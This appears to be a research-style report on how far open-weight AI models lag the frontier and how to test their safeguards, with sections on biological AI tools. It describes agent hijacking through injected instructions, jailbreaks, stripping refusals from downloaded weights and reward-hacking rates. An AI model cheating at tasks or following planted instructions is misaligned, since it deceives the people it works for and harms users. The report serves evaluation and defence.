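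The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result. CAISI judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity and about six months behind GPT-5.2 overall. Newer models had already overtaken both, and in its full assessment CAISI found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

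### Why Epoch AI's months and points disagree

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points) since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, averaged over a much longer period that began in January 2023.

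The two figures for 2026 seem inconsistent at first. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about 7 months of progress, not 4.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. The index is uncertain, so Epoch recalculated it many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of those resamples. A model can therefore count as caught up even if it is probably still weaker. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The 8-point gap compares central scores, with no allowance for uncertainty.

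The remaining month is easier to explain, because the frontier moves in jumps and was rising faster than its long-run trend at the time. It rose at about 18 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and at that rate a rise of 8 points takes a little over five months.

The four-month figure for the lag suits a cautious programme because it estimates when an open-weight model might have caught up. The six-month figure is the better estimate of when it probably did. Anyone who quotes four months beside 8 points should say that the two are based on different standards.

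The subtraction can also be done for individual models, using the scores Epoch collected in September 2026. In this table, each model's lag is measured from the first frontier model with at least the same central score.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | First frontier model to match or beat it | Lag | Gap on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months | 7.6 points |
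| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months | 10.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months | 5.2 points |

Kimi K2.6 scored two points less than Gemini 3 Pro. If a tester treats that as a tie, the lag is counted from the next frontier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, and falls to 4.3 months. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the score gap grew from 7.6 points to 10.7 while the lag barely changed. GLM-5.2 then improved on K2.6 by only one point in two months, so the lag grew until Kimi K3 cut it again. The lag also depends on which release date is used. AISI reported that Kimi K3's weights were due only at the end of July, about two weeks after the model itself. A lag calculated from one release can easily be two months longer or shorter than one calculated a few weeks later,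 which is why Epoch averages over every day in the period.

The most recent calculation has the same limitation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are mostly longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used a version of Epoch's index built for cybersecurity and found that GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, which measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

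Researchers disagree on whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had shrunk in cybersecurity, while *How far behind are open models* finds that it has grown since DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, found a lag of 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. Other measurements show no such convergence, so a programme is safer assuming that the lag will stay within its recent range than projecting a trend.

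### Models that run on one graphics card

The best open-weight models are free to download but too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and its recommended set-up uses dozens of specialised processors. Most users would rent access from a hosting company, which could in principle monitor them or cut them off. A hosting company can't do this when people run a model on their home computers, so how soon capabilities reach models that small needs a separate estimate.

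In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It first calculated the largest model that would fit on the card. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes of usable memory. A model with 40 billion parameters, compressed to about half a byte per parameter, needs about 20 gibibytes, and the text it is processing and other overheads take up most of the rest. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the frontier, and measured the average time lag between them. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and science, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare models' answers.

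The 40-billion-parameter limit assumes fairly short texts. Epoch notes that a reasoning model's long answers can take up 15 gibibytes of memory, which by the same arithmetic would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. For long autonomous tasks, which matter most for many dangerous uses, the lag on a home computer is probably longer than the headline figure.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject up to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate for gaming cards. Epoch's September index data allow a rough check, using two models from April 2026 that are within the 40-billion-parameter limit. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0, a level first passed by o3 twelve months earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4, which o1 had passed more than fifteen months earlier. Two models on a different index cannot show that the lag has grown, but they don't support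 using the lower end of the 2025 range today. Mozilla's comparison also shows a large gap, with the best model for a single processor 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index. However, some of the processors it counts are made for data centres and have several times the memory of a gaming card.

### How fast the price falls

To measure the lag for cheap models, a tester has to choose a price below which a model counts as cheap. The lag is the time from when any model first reached the score to when a model below that price first did.

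Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost drops to a tenth of its original level after about 11 months at 13-fold a year, and after about 17 months at 5-fold.

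The rates behind these averages differ greatly between tests. According to Epoch, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within 18 months the price had dropped to 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and only a 3.2-fold fall on another. An evaluator should therefore measure the price of the dangerous task itself, as AISI did, and use a general rate only when nothing better is available.

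Frontier developers can also bring frontier capabilities to cheaper models themselves. OpenAI's cheaper Sol caught up with GPT-6 Astra in under ten weeks, faster than any of the open-weight estimates. A programme that tracks only downloadable models would miss such cases.

### What distorts the estimates

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes models behind the frontier look closer to it than they are. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see. The gap is probably wider on private benchmarks because developers of open models train towards the public tests or fail to remove test questions from their training data. Epoch gives a similar warning about small models.

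Some of the difference between public and private tests may have other causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped closed models. Both problems would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. The true lag in general ability is probably longer than the public estimate, but it may be shorter than ten months.

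Weak elicitation can make the measured lag too long or too short, depending on which model it affects. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete cyber tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus also found that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of the lag. A comparison is therefore almost useless if one model gets several times the other's budget. AISI gave its models equal budgets, and when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. But it did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so the real lag may be a little shorter than it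 reported.

Unreleased models have the opposite effect, making the measured lag too short. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test results, and companies sometimes withhold their strongest ones. If a developer has a model for three months before outsiders can test it, the lag counted from public release is three months shorter than the lag counted from when the capability first existed.

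Sudden jumps are the hardest problem, because an average of past lags is a good guide only if followers repeat each step at about the same speed. AISI describes the advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier as it stood before that jump, and AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump itself. Progress at the general frontier has also sped up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November. The earlier trend would have given about 168. If open-weight models stay the same number of months behind, the gap in points will grow.

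Some evidence already suggests that followers are catching up in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had been published but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. This came less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The task was easier than the one Mythos did, because a fix reveals where the flaw is, so GLM-5.3 had not necessarily matched Mythos. But the result shows that a programme should test each leading open-weight model on the dangerous task as soon as the model comes out, without waiting for the average lag to pass.

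## Testing safeguards and behaviour below the frontier

Testing each leading open-weight model on a dangerous task shows what the model can do. How much a user can get from it also depends on its safeguards, which do not necessarily improve with capability. A weaker model that attempts every harmful task can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses most of them.

### How a weaker model can carry more risk

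For a single attempt at a harmful task:

chance of a harmful result = (chance the model makes a real attempt) × (chance it succeeds if it does)

Capability tests estimate the second factor, and safeguards reduce the first. Figures in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) show how the two can trade off. CAISI used ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards. Since 21.4 divided by 38.1 is 0.56, GLM-5.2 is more useful to an attacker than Opus if Opus's safeguards stop more than about 44% of attempts. For Mythos Preview, the threshold is about 63%.

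These break-even points are rough, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and safeguards may stop some tasks more often than others. A lack of safeguards also doesn't help with a task the model can't do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's compliance is therefore of little use to an attacker who needs to run their own code on the target.

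The nonprofit SaferAI found that two models only a few months apart in capability differed greatly in how often they refused tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk."

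SaferAI's result does not show that Opus 4.7 would resist a determined attacker. Safeguards on closed models can be weak too. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their services for every user at once, which Z.ai cannot do for copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

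Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, written a week after Kimi K3 came out, accepted that users could strip the model's guardrails but argued that Chinese open models did not appear capable enough to do much damage. Joint British and American tests from the same week partly support this. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step network attack that AISI set GLM-5.2, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. However, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so Semafor's view was more plausible for well-defended organisations than for small, poorly protected ones. That view is harder to defend now that GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox.

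### US government evaluations of Chinese open models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with the US models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The US group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so open weights alone may not explain the difference. DeepSeek's safety training probably accounts for much of it.

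In apparent conflict with SaferAI's results, CAISI found ten months later that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. This is probably because CAISI wrote each request with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, whereas the ExploitBench tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused, look more like ordinary security work. A programme that tests refusals only with openly malicious requests could therefore give a good score to a model that will carry out an attack. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones.

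CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched on, which are filters that run alongside the model and check requests or answers. It tested the Chinese models without such filters, as they would run if someone hosted them independently. This is the right comparison for estimating what people can get from each model, but it can't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

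CAISI has not tested the same things each time:

| Model and date of evaluation | Refusals and jailbreaks | Agent hijacking | Political censorship or propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI), July 2026 | Only as noted during cyber tests | No | No |

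CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so it did not test whether the model would refuse to help an attacker.

The censorship tests show that behaviour can also depend on the language of the prompt. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. An evaluation only in English would have missed the higher rate. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

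### Cheating and hijacking in AI agents

Refusal tests concern users who want to do harm, but an AI agent can also cause harm while working for an honest user, by cheating at the task or following an attacker's instructions.

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on US frontier models. The DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords in simulations. GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, and it withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed US models.

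Reward hacking is the term for exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures both problems in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* published some of the results:

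| Test | Model | Weights | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |
| Hijacked within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% |
| Hijacked within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% |
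| Hijacked within 15 attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% |
| Hijacked within 15 attacks | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Open | 94.3% |

Open-weight models generally did worse, and those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, were also among the worst for reward hacking. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in at least half of their runs. Capability rank does not reliably predict reward hacking either. Gray Swan lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, from their developers' cheaper lines, among the models with the lowest rates. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, so a model's developer may be a better guide than its price or overall score.

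*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed evidence on how capability relates to reward hacking, though it found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies that Gray Swan ran the scenarios repeatedly. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could change with a different set of scenarios, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to explain that way. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, advises aiming for a rate very close to zero because agents come across loopholes many times a day. If an agent met 20 loopholes in a day and its choices were independent, a 4.1% rate would give it a 57% chance of cheating at least once that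 day, and a 0.8% rate would give it a 15% chance.

The hijacking rates depend heavily on how many attacks the testers tried. If the 15 attacks were independent, Nemotron's 94.3% would correspond to about 17% for a single attack. A programme should therefore not compare these rates with results from a test that allowed a different number of attacks. With enough attempts, even the strongest models can be hijacked. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models and hijacked every model at least once.

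Gray Swan runs private evaluations for AI companies, which is a possible conflict of interest, but it pays for the public ones itself. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model had the worst hijacking rate.

### Safeguards lost when a model is cut down

Companies often shrink a model to run on phones, in cars or on other small hardware. The smaller version is a different system, and its safeguards may be weaker. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside studied early exit, which saves computation by skipping some of a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation.

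*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) tested three open models that answer questions about images. The researchers paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures and skipped layers in the part of the model that processes the picture. All three models became more likely to give harmful answers. For LLaVA-1.5, an automatic classifier judged between 51% and 65% of the answers harmful, depending on which of three sets of requests the researchers used. These figures are averages over all the points at which picture processing could stop early.

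They then retrained LLaVA-1.5 to respond safely at the different exit points. The rate of harmful answers fell from 64.6% to 38.0% on one set of requests, from 50.6% to 10.5% on another and from 62.7% to 42.4% on the third. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about images barely changed. More than a third of the answers on two of the three sets were still harmful, so TechRadar's *Researchers find a way to address the problem of AI forgetting* overstates the result when it reports that the retrained model consistently refused to give unsafe answers.

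The averages include some versions that no company would sell. Accuracy on ordinary image questions was about 25% for exits in the first third of the layers, against 74% for exits in the last third. But even for exits in the last third, the classifier judged about half of the answers harmful before retraining. LLaVA-1.5 is an old, small model, and early exit is only one way to cut a model down, so these rates do not predict what would happen to a current model. They show that a cut-down model can lose safeguards while keeping much of its usefulness, and that a refusal test on the full version is not enough to assess the cut-down one.

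CAISI dealt with a milder form of this problem when it tested GLM-5.2. It ran a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users, and it checked that two capability scores matched the developer's. Anyone who compresses the model further to fit a smaller machine should check refusals as well as capability.

### What a refusal rate is worth when users can change the weights

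A common objection to refusal tests is that a reassuring score means little for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI largely agrees. It tested only how easily GLM-5.2 can be misused through prompts, and it describes the results as a lower bound. An attacker who can alter the model faces effectively no refusals, so the first factor in the formula becomes one and the model's capability determines the risk.

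Changing the weights can also raise the second factor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai judged the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Few attackers have Z.ai's skill or computing power, but the example shows how much capability fine-tuning alone can add to released weights.

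The reply is right about skilled attackers, but many people never change a model's weights, either because they lack the knowledge or hardware or because they use a hosted service that does not let them. Honest companies have no reason to remove safeguards, and they need the default model to resist hijacking and not cheat. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter says in iAfrica's report that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model has reasonable alignment "by default". Refusal rates for default weights are therefore weak evidence about determined misuse, but their hijacking and reward-hacking rates are directly relevant to everyday use.

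### Choosing the version, the access and the score

A tester has to decide which version of a model to test, how to reach it and what to count as a failure. The right choices depend on who might cause the harm:

| Who might cause the harm | What to test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of a hosted service | The service with all its filters on | Harmful tasks completed |
| A skilled attacker with a downloaded copy | A local copy with refusals removed under secure conditions | Harmful tasks completed |
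| An outsider attacking an honest company's agent | The company's actual version and tools | Successful hijackings |
| An agent left to work without supervision | The company's actual version and tools | Cheating and other unwanted actions |

Testing a hosted service can give different results from testing a local copy with the same weights. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, and warns that tests of the developers' services might give different results, especially for safeguards. Hosting companies may add filters or send some requests elsewhere. Semafor reports that Anthropic's Fable makes users switch to a less powerful model even for simple biology questions. A biology test of that service therefore partly measures the weaker model.

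None of CAISI's published tests of GLM-5.2 used weights with the refusals removed, so they don't cover the second row of the table. GLM-5.2 attempted every task on ExploitBench, so removing the refusals would probably change little there. But it sometimes refused sensitive biology questions, so testing the default weights could understate what an attacker would get.

Counting refusals takes less work than checking whether the model completed a harmful task, but it can overstate or understate how much the model helps. A model may agree to help and give a useless answer. CAISI found that the most effective public jailbreak often made GLM-5.2's answers to malicious cyber requests less detailed. CAISI's biology test measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A model may also refuse one question and later help with the same goal as part of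 a longer task.

Where testers can check success safely, as on a simulated network, they should run the same tasks with the safeguards off and then with them on. The first score estimates what the model can do, and the second estimates what a customer can get it to do. CAISI came close to this with ExploitBench, but with the safeguards on it reported how many messages, out of a maximum of 300, each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, rather than how far the attack had got. Publishing a score for the attack with the safeguards on would show whether GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.8 was more useful to an attacker, without relying on a break-even estimate.

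## Finding and testing specialised models

The tests described so far give a model a task in ordinary language and check what it writes or does in response. These tests cannot be used on many specialised systems, because those systems do not work in language. Biology models are a good example, and researchers have tried to list them, rank them by potential for misuse and test them together with language models.

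### Why question-and-answer tests do not work on a protein model

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the models represent a protein by its chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape and its function. A user enters what they know about a protein and masks the rest, and the model predicts the masked part. The output is a sequence of amino acids or a set of coordinates.

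ESM3 is a protein model, so it can't answer biology exam questions, and it can neither provide a plan to make a weapon nor refuse to. The upper-bound argument doesn't help either, because it requires the stronger model to be at least as good at the same task. A chatbot's failure to design a protein unaided is almost no evidence of what ESM3 can do.

Screening by training compute can also miss such models. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each training token. With the 771 billion tokens they cite, the small version would have needed about 6.5 × 10^21 operations,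 less than a hundredth of the reported figure.

Without a test, evaluators have to rely on judgement. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe these judgements as subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Testing would help settle the disagreement, but the tests have to use the model's own format.

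One such test, *ViroBench* (2026), used 58,314 viral sequences to evaluate 66 genome models in 18 scenarios. The models classify sequences in 12 scenarios and generate them in the other 6. Performance dropped sharply when the sequences came from different branches of the viral family tree or different periods from those in the models' training data. This is mildly reassuring, since designing something new means going beyond known examples.

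The reassurance applies only to the versions tested, because users can retrain open biological models, as they can open language models. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, other researchers then fine-tuned the model on data about such viruses and gave it a modest ability in the area its developers had tried to exclude.

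Most biological models have no safeguards to test. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards on 95% of the frontier language models in its database of notable models, but only 1.4% of the other biological models. What a user can get from most of these tools therefore depends on how capable the tool is and whether the user can obtain it and knows how to use it.

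### How the Global Risk Index sorted more than a thousand tools

Before a programme can test specialised models, it has to find them. The most systematic attempt in biology is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, sets out how the team worked:

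1. They defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design, predicting the properties of pathogens, and automating experiments.
2. They searched for tools in each category. The scientific literature yielded 890, experts suggested 196 more and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131.
3. They shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities for their field, and reduced these to 57 that covered a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.
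4. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability.
5. They combined the scores to decide whether a tool needed action.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capability scores run from "very low" to "critical" and depend partly on which properties of a pathogen a tool could help to alter. Scoring maturity and availability separately makes sense because a powerful method that only its inventors can run is a less urgent problem than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download and use.

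RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools "Red" (high concern), 15 "Amber" (follow up case by case), and the other 29 as needing no immediate action. Chan and colleagues add that 82.5% of the 57 had at least one open-source component and that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open, which would be 8 of the 13 Red tools. They count 1,107 tools in the original search, slightly fewer than Zakaria does, but the results for the 57 agree.

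The Index found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it is to obtain. If developers had been holding back their most dangerous tools, the more capable ones would have been harder to obtain. A programme therefore can't assume that an openly available tool is harmless, or use openness to identify dangerous ones. However, the sample of 57 tools is too small to rule out a weak relationship, because a correlation would have to be about 0.26 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

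The 23% of tools rated Red is also not an estimate for biological tools in general. The team looked for the most advanced tools and then chose among them for variety, so dangerous tools are probably much more common among the 57 than among the original thousand. Hanke and colleagues say most biological models pose no substantial risk.

The Index is a way of deciding what to test. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools in more depth, including by having people try to misuse them under controlled conditions. The list goes out of date quickly, because most of its 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory to keep the list current. A language model trained for the field will read technical descriptions and help with preliminary screening, and experts will then review the tools that look most important.

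A programme that relies on general lists of AI models is likely to miss many specialised ones. In a short hackathon project, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) compared two of Epoch AI's databases. The specialised one listed several versions of RFdiffusion, a tool for designing proteins, while the general one listed only the original. ProteinMPNN, another widely used design tool, was in neither. The ESM models were classed as general-purpose, so a search for protein-engineering models did not return them. These few examples can't show how many tools are missing, but they show that a search should use several sources and shouldn't depend on one label.

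Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University propose reviewing risky models before anyone builds them. They argue that tests that work across biological models are hard to design because the models differ so much in what they do and how they work. Some tests would also need laboratory work with safe substitute organisms, which many academic developers cannot afford. But developers often know the purpose of a biological model from the start. EVEScape, for example, was designed to predict viral mutations that evade the immune system. Hanke and colleagues would require a review if a model could reasonably be expected to have a dangerous capability or if its developers planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data.

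Early review would work best for narrow tools. A broad model of proteins or genomes may have abilities that its developers did not plan, and reviewers may disagree about which of them were foreseeable. Hanke and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers who expect to lose time or funding because of a review have a reason not to ask for one. Early review could reduce the number of models that need testing, but a programme would still have to measure what the riskiest ones can do.

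### What text-based safety tests miss

General language models can also write protein sequences, which ordinary safety tests are poor at judging. A test for harmful text can detect a dangerous instruction, but a protein sequence looks like random letters whether it is dangerous or meaningless.

Researchers at Peking University measured the problem. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, gave 32 general language models 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins. They did not test specialised protein models, but used some as measuring instruments. Each response went through three filters:

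- Did the model comply with the request?
- Did the response contain a sequence that resembles a real protein, according to two specialised protein models?
- Did a separate classifier predict that the protein would be toxic?

The main score is the share of all requests for which the response passed every filter:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ (complied)ᵢ × (plausible)ᵢ × (predicted toxic)ᵢ

Each term is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the product zero.

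Scores ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. Across the 32 models, refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with score (rank correlation −0.05). The five models that refused more than 90% of requests all scored 1.1% or less, but below that level refusal rate was a poor guide to score. The ten models that refused nothing scored between 0% and 24.4%, and the weakest of them were harmless on this test only because they couldn't write a plausible protein.

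Evaluations need to measure refusals and ability separately. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of requests and scored 24.1%, while DeepSeek-V3 refused none and scored 24.4%. Dividing each score by the share of requests the model answered gives a success rate of about 42% for GPT-5.2 and 24% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.2 was much better at the task, but its refusals lowered its overall score to about the same level as DeepSeek-V3's.

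The results also show that testing only a developer's strongest model can understate the risk from its other models. Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.7%, against 31.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash refused less often, which explains part of the gap, but it also succeeded more often on the requests it answered (about 54%, against about 40% for Pro).

Quan and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the sequences that had passed all three filters. The best model identified only 17.5% of them. A programme that uses a language model to grade answers, as many do, would miss most of the sequences that pass these filters.

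These scores do not measure how many real toxins the models designed. The researchers did not make any of the proteins in a laboratory, and a sequence that passes the filters might not fold properly or have any effect in a living body. The toxicity filter is particularly weak evidence because it uses only the proportions of amino acids in a sequence. For models that scored at least 1%, it typically flagged about 95% of the sequences it checked, so most of the difference between models came from whether they complied and whether their proteins were plausible. The finding about refusal rates is more secure than any individual score because a rough measure of what the models produced is enough to support it.

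### Testing language models that use protein design tools

A language model doesn't need to design proteins itself if it can operate a specialised model that does. Most biosecurity tests had examined the two kinds of system separately. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested them together in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), where "BAIM" stands for biological AI model.

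ABLE has nine tasks, all from one project to redesign a viral protein. In one, the agent produces an overall plan. The other eight cover the work itself, such as finding data, choosing suitable tools, running ProteinMPNN and interpreting results from AlphaFold 3. The agent receives the correct results of earlier steps where it needs them, so a mistake in one task does not carry over to the others. Each agent attempted each task ten times and received a score between 0 and 1.

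For comparison, the researchers recruited 11 experts in protein design and related fields. The experts did three of the tasks, with time limits of one, four and two hours, and could not use AI assistants. These are the average scores:

| Task | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Running the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
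| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The best agents did better than the experts at planning and choosing designs, and about as well at running the tool. The planning result may overstate the agents' advantage, because the experts had only an hour and a language model marked the plans against a checklist, which favours long and thorough answers.

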